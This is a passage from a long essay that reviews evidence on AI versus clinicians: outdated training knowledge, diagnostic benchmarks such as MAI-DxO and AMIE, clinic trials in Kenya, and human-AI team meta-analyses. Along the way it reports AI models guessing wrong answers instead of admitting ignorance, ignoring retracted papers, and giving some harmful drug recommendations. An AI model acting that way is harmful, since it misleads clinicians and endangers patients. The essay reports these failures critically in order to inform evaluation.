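A model cannot recall from training anything published after its cut-off date. A less obvious problem is that when experts change their minds about a treatment, the training text still contains decades of papers recommending the old approach and, at first, only a few recommending the new one.

In *Facts Fade Fast* (2025), Juraj Vladika and colleagues tested eight language models on questions drawn from systematic reviews. On 512 questions, the medical consensus had changed over time, and all eight models tended to give outdated answers. This could happen whenever a guideline changes, and readers can't tell from a fluent answer how old its information is. The review by Choudhry and colleagues suggests that older doctors may also be out of date, but a hospital can email its doctors about a new guideline.

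Retracted papers, which journals withdraw because of error or fraud, cause a similar problem. Mike Thelwall and colleagues asked GPT-4o mini, a small and fairly old model, to assess the quality of 217 papers that had been retracted or had other serious problems (*Does ChatGPT Ignore Article Retractions and Other Reliability Concerns?*, 2025). None of its 6,510 reports mentioned the retractions or errors. When they asked whether claims from some of these papers were true, it answered positively about two-thirds of the time.

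Retrieval can fix much of this if the software is designed to check a document's date and whether a journal has retracted it. A search that ranks passages only by how closely they match the question could easily put an old guideline first.

### Guessing instead of admitting ignorance

A source with gaps in its knowledge is much safer if it admits them. Leading language models now differ enormously in this respect.

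The testing firm Artificial Analysis measures how often a model gives a wrong answer instead of declining when it can't answer a question correctly. Its *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (November 2026) reports a rate of 59% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra at maximum effort. Its *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (October 2026) reports 50% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 at maximum effort, 11% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at high effort and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon. The test covers general knowledge, not medicine specifically, so the rates for clinical questions could be quite different.

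A rate of 59% means that the model gives wrong answers to 59% of the questions it can't answer, not that 59% of all its answers are wrong. Suppose a doctor asks two models the same 100 questions, and each model can't answer 20 of them. The model with a 59% rate would give about 12 wrong answers and decline 8 questions, while the model with a 4% rate would give about one wrong answer and decline 19. The doctor could look up the 19, but wouldn't know which 12 of the first model's 92 answers were wrong. Models also differ in how many questions they can answer, so the one that guesses least isn't necessarily the best source.

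### Gaps that wider reading can't fill

A system that had read every medical paper would still have a distorted picture of the evidence, because researchers and companies don't publish everything they find. Erick Turner and colleagues showed this in *Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials and Its Influence on Apparent Efficacy* (2008), using the US Food and Drug Administration's reviews of 74 antidepressant trials. The agency judged 38 of the trials (51%) positive, but 94% of the published trials appeared positive, because companies had left most of the unfavourable trials unpublished and written up others as successes. Even someone who had read every journal article on these trials would have overestimated how well the drugs worked.

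Some patients are also missing from the research. Trials of anticoagulants have commonly excluded people with severe kidney disease or a high risk of bleeding, so even perfect recall of those trials may be little help in treating someone like Dr Parker's patient.

Models also can't get some of the text. PubMed holds titles, abstracts and keywords rather than whole articles. PubMed Central, its companion archive, has the full text of over 10 million articles, but many are under copyright and closed to text mining, as *The word and the way* explains. AI companies rarely disclose their exact training data, and some have licensed material from publishers, so it is hard to know how many full articles a given model was trained on.

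An abstract may report that a drug worked but omit how many patients bled or which patients the trial excluded. A doctor with a hospital library subscription might be able to read those details when the AI system can't, although Mac Sweeney points out that paywalls shut out many clinicians too.

Models trained on patients' records also have gaps. The data for the published Comet models ended in April 2025, so if Epic released those same models in March 2027, they would include no data from the previous 23 months. Epic says it designed the models to improve as it adds data, which should reduce the delay.

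### What clinicians know that no paper records

Clinicians know many useful things that nobody would publish. A doctor may know that the ward upstairs has too few nurses tonight to watch a patient closely, that the local laboratory is slow at weekends, or that the last three patients sent to a particular clinic never got an appointment. If Dr Parker plans to monitor a patient closely, the shortage of nurses could matter more than any trial. A hospital could put some of this into its software, but much of it changes from week to week.

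Doctors also remember what happened to their own patients, which is valuable but can mislead them. Choudhry and colleagues studied doctors who had a patient bleed seriously while taking warfarin, an anticoagulant that prevents strokes in people with an irregular heartbeat (*Impact of Adverse Events on Prescribing Warfarin in Patients with Atrial Fibrillation*, 2006). Afterwards, these doctors' odds of prescribing warfarin to similar patients fell by 21%. Doctors who had a patient suffer a stroke while not taking warfarin didn't significantly change their prescribing.

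One bad bleed is very weak evidence of the average risk, so those doctors probably gave it too much weight. They also seem to have felt worse about harm they had caused than about harm they had failed to prevent. Dr Parker's caution about bleeding could have the same causes, and she might not be aware of them.

### Which parts of the claim hold up

AI almost certainly recalls more of the literature than any clinician. No clinician could read more than a tiny fraction of what a leading language model has learned from, and the model's recall of well-documented facts is now very reliable. AI's advantage in cases is just as large, but only for systems such as Curiosity, which learned from the records of 118 million people. Few hospitals have used these systems, and a doctor who asks a chatbot about a patient is not drawing on those records.

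The claim that AI recalls more of the literature than clinicians do is much weaker for rare diseases, recent changes in practice and the sources of particular findings, at least when a model relies on recall from training. Retrieval fixes much of this, but it leaves AI with only greater speed and thoroughness than a doctor with a search engine. Those advantages still matter, especially in the middle of the night. Models vary so much in how reliably they flag gaps in their knowledge that a hospital would need to test its chosen model on medical questions.

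## Whether wider recall leads to better clinical decisions

Recalling a guideline does not guarantee that the patient benefits. *NPCBench* (2026), a test on a cancer of the upper throat, treats recall of the guideline as only the first step. A specialist must then stage the tumour from images, fit the treatment to the patient and revise it as side effects appear. In medicine generally, a doctor or an AI system can recall the right facts but miss the diagnosis, or make the right diagnosis but choose the wrong treatment. Even a well-chosen treatment may not help the patient. Most comparisons of AI with physicians test diagnosis, a few test treatment decisions, and very few track patient outcomes.

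### Six experiments and 76 emergency patients

*Performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks* (Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues, *Science*, April 2026) is the broadest comparison so far. It compares models from OpenAI's o1 series with hundreds of physicians on six kinds of task. Many of the physicians had worked through the same cases for earlier studies.

The experiment closest to clinical practice used 76 randomly selected patients from the emergency department of Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. The o1 model and two attending (fully qualified) physicians listed possible diagnoses from the information available at three points in each visit. Two other attending physicians graded the lists without knowing who or what had written them. The table gives the share of patients for whom the model and each physician identified the exact diagnosis or a very close one.

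| Point in the visit | o1 | Physician 1 | Physician 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Triage on arrival | 67.1% | 55.3% | 50.0% |
| Seen by the emergency physician | 72.4% | 61.8% | 52.6% |
| Admission to a ward or intensive care | 81.6% | 78.9% | 69.7% |

Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors* (2026) describes one of these patients. The model flagged lupus, an autoimmune disease that can inflame the heart, as a possible cause of the patient's illness based on the records, and this proved correct.

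At triage, the model was right or nearly right about 51 patients, and the physicians about 42 and 38. By admission, its lead over the better physician had shrunk from nine patients to two and was no longer statistically significant. Much of the model's advantage over that physician was therefore that it reached the diagnosis sooner. A few hours can decide whether someone with a clot in the lung survives, but they make little difference in many other illnesses.

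The two physicians worked from text, as the model did, and hadn't examined the patients. The comparison is therefore a fair test of reading records, but it leaves out anything a doctor would notice at the bedside. In Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to study evaluating performance of a large language model*, Gustavo Carneiro of the University of Surrey pointed out that the task was giving a second opinion, not making decisions in real time. Wei Xing of the University of Sheffield objected that nobody had analysed which patients the model fails. Its errors might be concentrated among elderly people or those who don't speak English, and an average would hide that. Brodeur and colleagues add that emergency decisions often depend less on the exact diagnosis than on how urgent the case is, where the patient should go and what to do immediately.

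The other experiments used written cases. On 143 difficult teaching cases published in the *New England Journal of Medicine* (NEJM), the o1-preview model listed the right diagnosis in 78.3% of cases and ranked it first in 52%. It outscored physicians on the 101 cases that had a human comparison. On six older cases that had never been made public, it scored 97%, against 74% for physicians using their usual references, but with so few cases the difference just missed statistical significance.

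On 20 teaching cases, o1-preview's written reasoning received a perfect score in 78 of 80 attempts, compared with 28 of 80 for attending physicians. But the model was not significantly better than the physicians at listing "cannot-miss" diagnoses, those that would be disastrous to overlook. This may be the paper's most important result for patient safety, but it is based on only 18 responses each from the model and the attending physicians, so the study could have missed a real difference in either direction.

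### Microsoft's simulated consultations

A written case presents all the facts at once, whereas a doctor has to ask for them. Nori, Daswani and colleagues (2025), in *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models*, tried to test this by turning 304 NEJM cases into simulated consultations. The human or AI making the diagnosis starts with two or three sentences about the patient and must request every further fact or test. A language model with the full case file answers the requests.

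Microsoft's own system, MAI-DxO, uses a single model to play five doctors. One keeps a ranked list of hypotheses, and another looks for evidence against the leading one. Its most accurate version solved 85.5% of the cases, while 21 physicians averaged 19.9%.

That contest was lopsided because all the physicians were generalists, 17 of them in primary care, and the researchers had told them not to use search engines or other outside references, partly because the original cases are online. Carvalho, Madden and Paramsothy (2025), in *AI vs doctors*, objected that the study had taken away the textbooks and colleagues that modern practice depends on.

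The final version appeared in *Science* in October 2026 and answers part of this objection. According to EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026), MAI-DxO solved 83% of the hard cases, physicians with textbooks and online references solved 36%, and physicians without them solved 22%. The Korean journalist 박 (2026) reports in *의사보다 낫네"…MS, 의학 진단 도구 'MAI-DxO' 공개* that the references included internet search. Physicians with references scored 14 points higher than those without, but 47 points lower than MAI-DxO. Web access might even have inflated the physicians' scores, since a search could have turned up the published answer unless Microsoft blocked it.

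Microsoft also added a set of more typical emergency department cases, on which MAI-DxO scored 80% and physicians 47%. The NEJM cases included no healthy people or people with harmless complaints, so Nori and colleagues couldn't measure how often the system would diagnose a disease the patient didn't have. The new set may have the same limitation, because 박 describes it as data on emergency admissions, and hospitals mostly admit people who are ill.

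The physicians still worked alone. A hospital would normally send such hard cases to a specialist or a team, but Microsoft included neither in the comparison. Nori and colleagues themselves asked whether a system with such broad knowledge should be compared with one doctor or a whole hospital. The comparison with individual doctors is reasonable for a rural clinic with one doctor, but it probably favors the AI too much for a patient at a teaching hospital.

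The study also tested fairly recent models. The Ukrainian journalist Сизов (2026) reports in *Microsoft каже, що їхній штучний інтелект перевершує діагностику лікарів у складних випадках* that GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released in April 2026, scored 72% on the hard cases with a simple prompt and nearly 87% as part of MAI-DxO. On the emergency cases it scored about 85% either way. So even without MAI-DxO, an ordinary commercial model did far better than the physicians. GPT-5.5 is already a generation behind OpenAI's current models, which may do better. But newer models aren't always better at this test, since the older GPT-5 scored 78.9% on the hard cases with a simple prompt, higher than GPT-5.5.

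### Whether recall explains the lead

AI now clearly outperforms individual generalists at diagnosis from text. This could be because it remembers more medicine or because it makes better use of the facts in front of it. If recall explains the gap, a doctor with a good search engine should be able to close it, but the physicians in Microsoft's study had a search engine and mostly did not catch up.

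GPT-5.5 has the same memory inside MAI-DxO as outside it, so the 15-point gain on hard cases came from asking better questions and checking the answers rather than from wider recall. Nori and colleagues describe a case that could be solved without any rare paper, in which a patient in hospital for alcohol withdrawal had swallowed hand sanitiser. OpenAI's o3 model on its own focused on antibiotic poisoning, ordered a brain scan among other tests and got the diagnosis wrong. Inside MAI-DxO, the same model asked about hand sanitiser before ordering any tests, and the patient admitted drinking it.

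One experiment by Brodeur and colleagues suggests the same thing. On five cases about what to do next for a patient, GPT-4 scored 42% and physicians using conventional references scored 34%. GPT-4 had learned from far more text than any doctor could read, but this gave it only a modest lead. The newer o1-preview scored 89%. The main change was that it is a reasoning model, but OpenAI may also have changed the training text, so reasoning may not explain the whole gain.

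*Multiple large language models versus experienced physicians in diagnosing challenging cases* sorted 928 wrong answers about patients with gastrointestinal symptoms by cause. Missing knowledge explained 19% and 32% of the errors of the two weakest models, about 4% of GPT-4o's, and none of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's or Claude 3 Opus's. The errors of these stronger models came mostly from ignoring or misreading clues in the case. All of the models are now old, and their successors presumably have fewer gaps in knowledge.

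Buckley, Conci and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching large language models to reason like expert diagnosticians*, come closest to testing recall directly. Their system, Dr. CaBot, lets a reasoning model, o3, search a large collection of clinical abstracts. Search raised o3's success at finding the paper behind a clinical claim from 27% to 54%. Across all the text-only tasks, including that one, accuracy rose only from 76% to 81%.

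Recall still matters, since nobody can diagnose a disease they have never heard of. Nori and colleagues attribute the AI's lead over physicians to its breadth of knowledge, because the NEJM cases cover more specialties than one doctor could master. That breadth probably explains much of its lead on rare diseases. But all the leading models have it. They seem to differ from one another, and from a doctor with a search engine, mainly in how well they gather and weigh the facts of the case.

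### Cases that a doctor has already written up

In a published case, somebody has already decided which facts matter. Buckley and colleagues measured how much this helps by revealing 377 NEJM cases a step at a time. After the first step, o3 had the right diagnosis somewhere on its list in 27% of cases. By the fifth, accuracy had risen by 28 percentage points. Doctors also do better as test results come in, but a score on complete cases is still a poor guide to how a system would do at the start of a consultation.

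Buckley and colleagues also tested Dr. CaBot on 72 patients whom doctors had referred to a national programme for undiagnosed diseases. From the referral letters alone, it named the specific disease or gene in 64% of cases. However, the answer counted as correct was often only the programme's leading hypothesis, and some letters evidently mentioned it. Among 26 patients whose letters did not, Dr. CaBot named it in 31% of cases, which is still impressive given that their own doctors had been unable to diagnose them.

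*Large Language Model Performance and Clinical Reasoning Tasks* (Rao et al., 2026) provides the strongest contrary result about reasoning. It tested 21 models on 29 standard cases, starting with little more than age, sex and symptoms. According to Mass General Brigham's *AI Remains Lacking in Clinical Reasoning Abilities*, every model got the final diagnosis right more than 90% of the time once it had all the information. Earlier in the case, every model failed more than 80% of the time to give an appropriate list of possible diagnoses. The models included GPT-5 and Grok 4, so the result isn't limited to obsolete software.

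The results from Rao and colleagues seem to conflict with the high scores that Brodeur and colleagues report, but the two studies graded different things. Brodeur and colleagues mostly checked whether the right disease was on the list. For Rao and colleagues, medical students graded the answers against the MSD Manual, a standard medical reference, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Gen AI chatbots continually struggle with differential diagnoses*. A list can include the disease the patient turns out to have and still omit others that a careful doctor would want to rule out. Rao and colleagues compared the models with one another rather than with doctors, so these scores don't show whether doctors would have made better lists.

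Sivanathan, Nageswaran and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning in Real World Clinical Care*, make the fullest case against trusting AI with patients whom no clinician has seen. They argue mostly from other people's studies rather than a new experiment, and several of them work for a company, Atman Labs. They think the problem is how language models are trained, not a lack of knowledge. A model learns to continue the text it has been given, and nothing in that training makes it check for what the patient hasn't mentioned.

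In one example, a 41-year-old woman tells an AI tool about a headache that began yesterday. She doesn't mention that it reached its worst within seconds, which would suggest bleeding around the brain. The tool sends her to routine follow-up without checking how quickly the pain peaked. In a test with 1,000 simulated headache consultations, models rarely identified cases where they had too little information to decide. When researchers cut the history to a fifth of its full length, the share of cases identified this way rose only from 5.2% to 13.8%.

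Sivanathan and colleagues also give figures for the Oxford study that Wachter cited. Three models identified the relevant condition in 94.9% of written scenarios, but in fewer than 34.5% when members of the public described them. The 1,298 participants did no better with AI than a control group did without it. The models were weak by current standards, and, as Emanuel and Baker-Butler objected, the participants were acting out symptoms they didn't have.

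A failure to ask questions may also be easier to correct than Sivanathan and colleagues suggest. MAI-DxO starts with almost no information and asks many questions. But the patient in Microsoft's simulation is a language model that answers accurately and in clinical language. A frightened person in an emergency department may misunderstand the question, forget a drug or hide how much they drink. The simulation tests whether a system asks the right questions, but it leaves out most of the difficulty of getting useful answers.

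### AMIE and the move into the clinic

Google's research system AMIE interviews patients itself. In text consultations with actors playing patients, it matched or beat primary care physicians on most measures of history-taking and diagnosis, as Sivanathan and colleagues acknowledge. They add that the physicians were not used to consulting by text, and that real patients, unlike actors with a script, may leave out details because they don't know they matter. Palepu (2026), in *AMIE, our research medical AI system, demonstrates real-time clinical video consultation capabilities*, describes a version that consults by video, also in simulated settings.

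In October 2026, *The Lancet* published a study in which AMIE took histories from 98 real patients before their appointments while physicians watched. Google announced the study in *Study in The Lancet suggests AI could improve patient-physician relationships* (Schaekermann, 2026). The physicians never had to stop a conversation on the safety grounds set in advance, though they corrected or added to as many as six, according to *Google's AI chatbot took medical histories from 98 real patients* (Live Well News, 2026). Google's parent company funded the study, which took place at one hospital and had no comparison group.

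Ninety-eight conversations without a stop offer only limited reassurance. If 3% of such conversations were dangerous enough to stop, a run of 98 without one would still happen about one time in 20. The patients were also a low-risk group. Sivanathan and colleagues point out that clinic staff had already judged that none needed emergency care, and that each had a single main complaint, spoke English and used a computer. These precautions were sensible for a first study, but they excluded the patients for whom a missed diagnosis would matter most.

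The same problem affects a study of an autonomous primary care system that Sivanathan and colleagues discuss. The system's leading diagnosis matched the clinician's in 96.3% of 1,094 encounters, but only after a filter had removed the cases in which the system's confidence was low. Among the removed cases, the figure was 87.0%. The researchers had also chosen encounters with one clinical problem and a fairly definite diagnosis. Agreement with the clinician is also an imperfect measure, because cases in which the clinician was wrong and the AI was right counted against the AI.

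### Choosing the treatment

Evidence about treatment is more limited, and it is mixed. In the *Science* study, o1-preview scored 89% and physicians 34%, one of the study's largest gaps, but the comparison used five written cases. Markers scored the answers against standards that 25 experts had agreed on. This kind of marking may favour long, thorough answers, which language models produce more easily than busy doctors do.

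By contrast, the doctors in the AMIE clinic study wrote better treatment plans than the AI, according to *Google AMIE Passes Peer Review With Limits* (Yesil, 2026). This may be partly because doctors who meet a patient can learn things that a chat beforehand doesn't reveal. If so, the result is stronger evidence that clinicians have information the system lacks than that they reason better. AMIE might write equally good plans if it had the examination findings and the full record.

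These comparisons don't help much with Dr Parker's patient. PE-TER's diagnosis is the same as Dr Parker's, a clot in the lung, so being better at diagnosis wouldn't be a reason to give either of them the final say. A marking scheme for treatment wouldn't reflect this patient's worry about anticoagulants.

### What happened to patients

Some of the best evidence from live care comes from Penda Health, a chain of primary care clinics in Nairobi. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom et al., 2025), a study conducted with OpenAI, covered 39,849 visits to 15 Penda clinics. An AI tool checked clinicians' notes during the visit and warned them of possible mistakes. Independent physicians who reviewed a sample of the visits found that clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors than those without it, but patients' own reports of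 how they fared didn't differ significantly between the two groups.

This fits the Kenyan trial that Ranji cited against the JAMA essay. AI support didn't reduce treatment failures in that trial. Fewer mistakes should eventually mean healthier patients, but the effect may be too small to see because most people who visit a primary care clinic get better anyway. Suppose 20 patients in 100 receive a wrong treatment, one wrong treatment in ten does lasting harm, and AI prevents 13% of the wrong treatments. AI would then spare about one patient in 400 from lasting harm. A trial with a few thousand patients could easily miss that benefit, even though it would be well worth having across a country.

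AI advice can also introduce errors. Sivanathan and colleagues describe a study in 16 Kenyan clinics where 99% of the AI's guidance agreed with local guidelines. Even so, 7.8% of encounters included a harmful recommendation, most often an unsuitable drug. Clinicians at least partly followed the harmful advice in 59% of those cases. A follow-up review found that no patient was harmed as a result.

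*Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* reports that about 94% of the AI's responses in primary care in Africa offered a new diagnostic idea. For a woman of 25 whose clinician had diagnosed only a runny nose, the AI identified signs of anaemia in her blood test and suggested iron deficiency. Only 1.6% of responses had major gaps in reasoning or misleading information, but one of these failed to suggest a pregnancy test for a woman of 28 with pain in the lower right abdomen. That omission could be fatal if the cause were an ectopic pregnancy (one outside the womb), whereas a missed iron deficiency can usually wait.

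In all the Kenyan studies, a clinician made the decision and the AI advised, so they provide little evidence about AI deciding alone. Trials of any kind are scarce. Sivanathan and colleagues cite a review of 4,609 studies of medical language models up to late 2025, of which only 19 were randomised trials using real-world data. The evidence for AI's superiority is therefore strong for diagnosis from written information, weak and mixed for treatment, and almost absent for patients' health.

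### A trial that would settle it

The decisive experiment would randomly assign patients, or whole clinics, to one of three groups. In the first, doctors would decide with their usual references and colleagues. In the second, the AI system would choose the diagnosis and treatment to offer, and a clinician would carry out the plan and intervene only on safety grounds fixed in advance. The third would test hybrid care, with doctors deciding after seeing the AI's advice. Patients in every group could refuse what they were offered.

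The trial would have to enrol people as they arrive, including those with several complaints, poor English or a possible emergency. Researchers who don't know each patient's group would count deaths, unplanned hospital admissions and missed serious diagnoses over perhaps three months. If doctors miss a serious diagnosis in 2% of patients and the AI in 1.5%, the trial would need about 11,000 patients in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

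Trials on this scale are feasible. In the Swedish MASAI trial of breast screening, Kristina Lång and colleagues randomly assigned about 106,000 women to standard reading of their mammograms or to reading with AI support, then followed them for two years to count the cancers that appeared between screenings. A trial that let a system choose treatments for sick people would be harder to run, and an ethics committee would probably insist on starting with low-risk conditions. That would be reasonable, but the results wouldn't apply to emergencies.

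Microsoft is planning a less ambitious study with Beth Israel Deaconess. Patients who consent will receive standard care and also talk to MAI-DxO, and researchers will compare its recommendations with the physicians'. This should show whether the system still outperforms physicians when the patients are real, which would be a major advance over testing it on simulated ones. But nobody will act on its recommendations, so the study can't establish whether following them would improve patients' outcomes.

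The model tested in a long trial may also be obsolete by the time the results appear. Researchers could add newer versions partway through, provided they pass the same safety checks, and report each version's results separately. To learn whether recall itself helps, they could give some clinics a system that can search the literature and others the same system without search.

Even the result of this trial would depend on how the researchers defined a good outcome. If they counted a serious bleed and a new clot as equally bad, they could rate as best an approach that many patients would not have chosen. They would need to ask patients at the start which outcomes they most want to avoid, and judge each result partly by those answers.

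## Whether a clinician's review improves or worsens the result

Emanuel and colleagues claim that doctors who correct a stronger AI system make care worse. Testing this requires scoring the clinician alone, the AI system alone and the two together on the same cases. Many studies leave out the score for the AI system alone, so although they can show whether AI helps doctors, they can't show whether a doctor's review improves or worsens the AI's results.

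### What the meta-analyses found

In *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) pooled 106 experiments that reported scores for people alone, AI alone and the two together. They measured differences with Hedges' g, which divides the gap between two averages by the spread of individual scores; 0.2 is usually considered small and 0.5 medium. People with AI outperformed people alone by 0.64 but fell 0.23 short of whichever did better alone, the people or the AI.

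The result depended heavily on whether people or the AI performed better alone. Where people outperformed the AI, the combination beat both, with a gain of 0.46 over the people alone. Where the AI was stronger, adding people lowered performance by 0.54 compared with the AI alone. In more than 95% of the systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's input, the arrangement most doctors want.

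In experiments by Cabrera and colleagues, which the meta-analysis includes, people working with an AI did worse than the AI alone at spotting fake hotel reviews, but better than either alone at identifying birds. On the reviews, the AI was right 73% of the time, people 55%, and people with AI 69%. On the birds, the AI was again right 73% of the time, people 81%, and people with AI 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI. If so, clinicians' corrections will tend to get worse, relative to the AI, as its advantage over clinicians grows.

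Only some of these experiments involved doctors. Others used students or online crowdworkers, who had less training and less at stake, and most of the AI was older than today's language models. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, updated the analysis with 420 papers on generative AI. They found that people working with AI showed a gain of 0.53 over people alone, but a loss of 0.35 against whichever did better alone, the person or the AI. Only 171 of the 1,955 comparisons included a score for the AI alone. AI agents did the searching and data extraction, and the researchers checked just 30 papers at each stage, so some of the figures may be wrong. But the pattern matches the earlier one, even though the two analyses share few studies.

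Comparing the clinician and AI together with whichever performs better alone is slightly unfair to the combination. Researchers learn which was better only after the experiment, but a hospital has to choose in advance. The higher of two uncertain scores also tends to be partly due to luck, which makes the combination look worse than it is. This matters when the scores are close, but it can't explain a large gap.

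Another objection is that the participants had little chance to improve. *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) re-analysed the 74 papers behind the 2024 result and attributed the pessimistic conclusion to experiments that neglected human learning. Someone who never finds out which answers were right can't learn when to trust the AI. The criticism of the experiments is fair, but many doctors lack the same feedback, because they often don't hear what happened to a patient they sent home.

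Reviews limited to health care mostly report that AI helps clinicians. *Large Language Models in Clinical Trial Recruitment* describes a 2025 meta-analysis by Liu and colleagues, covering 52 studies of human-AI teams. The AI generally improved clinicians' performance, but teams outperformed both the clinician alone and the AI alone less often than expected. *AI Consilium* (2026) cites a 2026 meta-analysis of language models by Wang and colleagues, in which clinicians with AI did better on average on several measures of diagnosis. The size of the benefit varied widely, and publication bias was a substantial risk. Most of the 140 studies reviewed in *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* also reported benefits, usually on short-term tasks rather than in patients' health. These findings are consistent with those of Vaccaro and colleagues, because a team can perform better than the clinician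 alone but worse than the AI alone.

### Trials with doctors

The trial that brought this problem to doctors' attention is now mainly of historical interest, because it used GPT-4. *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) gave 50 physicians an hour to work through up to six difficult written cases. All of them could use their normal references, and half could also use GPT-4. Graders scored their reasoning, final diagnosis and next steps. The researchers also ran GPT-4 by itself, with instructions they had refined beforehand.

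GPT-4 barely helped the physicians, but when used alone it scored 16 points higher than physicians working without it. Goh and colleagues suggested that physicians had written poor prompts, clung to their first impressions or dismissed correct suggestions. *Augmentation or erosion?* points out that the trial didn't test any of these explanations.

Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026), in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, used the same cases and scoring but tried to fix the prompting by giving GPT-4 detailed instructions to analyse each case, compare its analysis with the clinician's and criticise both. Some of the 70 clinicians saw the AI's analysis before giving their own, and others gave theirs first.

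*Randomized Controlled Trial of Large Language Model–Assisted Diagnostic Accuracy in Nephrology* (Bentegeac, Le Guellec and colleagues, 2026) used a stronger model, GPT-5, on complex kidney cases. Three-quarters of the 97 participants were kidney specialists. Those in the AI group answered first, then saw GPT-5's suggestion and could change their answer. An answer counted as correct if the right diagnosis was among the top three.

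| Trial | Clinicians alone | Clinicians with AI | AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goh and colleagues | 74% | 76% | 92% |
| Everett and colleagues | 75% | 85% (AI first), 82% (clinician first) | 87% |
| Bentegeac and colleagues | 37% | 58% | 77% |

The trials scored different things, so results can be compared only within each row. GPT-4 alone did about equally well in both trials, so the better workflow probably explains much of the clinicians' improvement. Even with that workflow, Everett and colleagues found no statistically significant difference between clinicians working with the AI and the AI alone.

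In the kidney trial, scores were about 20 points lower when a doctor had the final say, even though most of the doctors were specialists. Almost all of the loss came from doctors not taking good advice. They started out wrong on 178 answers that GPT-5 got right, and corrected only 85 of them. Only one of 69 answers that were right at first became wrong after a bad suggestion.

Results on treatment are slightly more favorable to doctors. *Calibrated Reliance on Large Language Models for Personalized Surgical Care* describes a second GPT-4 trial, in which 92 physicians answered questions about managing patients. Those with GPT-4 scored 6.5 points higher than those without it and took about two minutes longer per case. They didn't clearly outperform GPT-4 alone, but there is no evidence that they made its results worse.

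*First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025, since updated with newer models) tested 101 generalist physicians on cases adapted from real questions that doctors had sent to specialists. Physicians with GPT-5.4 wrote better plans than those without AI, but worse ones than many AI systems produced alone. The physicians with GPT-5.4 averaged fewer than two rounds of messages with it per case and left out many of its sound recommendations.

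However, if the physicians had added everything GPT-5.4 suggested to their own plans, the combined plans would have outscored both the physicians' plans and GPT-5.4's. So the physicians had thought of useful things that GPT-5.4 had missed. The scoring ignored cost, which may have favored these longer plans, but the result is still good evidence that physicians can add something.

The claim that review lowers accuracy therefore holds fairly well for written diagnostic cases where the AI is clearly more accurate than doctors. But the doctors in these trials had only the text, so the trials probably overstate how much harm review would do on a ward, though nobody knows by how much.

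### A faster diagnosis that was no more accurate

*AI Diagnosing Rheumatic Disease?* (MedPage Today, September 2026) reported on ALLIANCE, a trial of Prof. Valmed, a language-model product certified for medical use in the European Union. Eighty-two physicians in Germany and Norway, about a quarter of them rheumatologists, each diagnosed three cases. Those with Prof. Valmed put the right disease first 33.3% of the time and took 94 seconds per case, compared with 35.0% and 206 seconds for those without it.

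Prof. Valmed alone also scored 33.3%, so the trial can't show that doctors waste good advice from a stronger system. It does show that certification for medical use doesn't guarantee that software will make doctors more accurate.

Saving nearly two minutes a case would help in a busy clinic, but the doctors also became overconfident. With Prof. Valmed, their average confidence was 57%, far above their accuracy. This is dangerous because an overconfident doctor may not order the test that would reveal a mistake. EMJ's *AI Speeds Chest X-Ray Reading but Not Accuracy* describes a similar result, in which five radiologists became faster and more confident with four commercial tools but no more accurate.

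Johannes Knitza, who led ALLIANCE, had also worked on a trial with a very different result. Roemer, Schlicker and colleagues (2025) found in *Large Language Models Enhance Diagnostic Reasoning of Medical Students in Rheumatology* that students with a language model got 77.5% of diagnoses right, compared with 32.4% for students without it. The students with the model also outperformed the model alone. This suggests that review doesn't always make a model's answers worse, although the trial was small, with 68 students and only a few cases.

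### Rejecting good advice and accepting bad advice

Algorithm aversion could explain why doctors ignore so much good advice. In *Algorithm Aversion* (2015), Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey asked people to bet on their own forecasts or an algorithm's. People who had watched the algorithm make mistakes were less likely to choose it, even when they had seen it outperform them. A doctor who remembers one absurd answer from an AI system may react the same way.

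Radiologists seem to have a milder version of this problem. *Third annual transplant AI symposium* summarises a study by Rajpurkar's team in which 227 radiologists read chest X-rays. The AI outperformed 78% of them on a standard measure of accuracy, but the radiologists did not improve on average when they saw its findings, because they gave those findings too little weight.

*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026), the Kenyan clinic trial that Ranji cited, offers some evidence from real care. Experts reviewed 1,000 of the AI's most serious alerts and rated 92% of its advice as mostly or definitely safe and appropriate. Clinicians followed the advice fully in only 20% of cases and partly in 57%, and the experts thought the clinician's response was justified in just 28%. This may help explain why the tool didn't clearly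 reduce treatment failures, though the trial couldn't rule out a modest benefit.

But people sometimes ignore good advice for reasons other than algorithm aversion. The kidney specialists may not have known that GPT-5 was better than they were at these cases, and it would be reasonable to distrust a source with no known record. A hospital could help by showing doctors how often its system has been right about similar patients.

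Automation bias has the opposite effect, leading doctors to follow AI advice even when it is wrong. Thomas Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to grade mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from an AI system (*Automation Bias in Mammography*, 2023). Very experienced radiologists chose the correct grade 82% of the time when the suggestion was right, but only 46% of the time when it was wrong. For inexperienced radiologists, the rate fell from 80% to 20%. Explanations may not help much. According to *AI Consilium*, Jabbour and colleagues found that deliberately biased AI advice made clinicians less accurate even when they saw a visual explanation of it.

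The same doctor can reject the system's best advice in one case and accept its worst in another, so the two biases don't cancel out. Their relative size depends on the system and the set-up. In *Human-AI Co-reasoning for Clinical Diagnosis with Evidence-Integrated Language Agent* (2026), physicians corrected between 35% and 47% of their wrong diagnoses after seeing AI advice, and each attending physician's corrections outweighed the right diagnoses they changed to wrong ones. This is an argument for giving doctors AI, but they still left most of their wrong diagnoses uncorrected.

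### Whether more time would help

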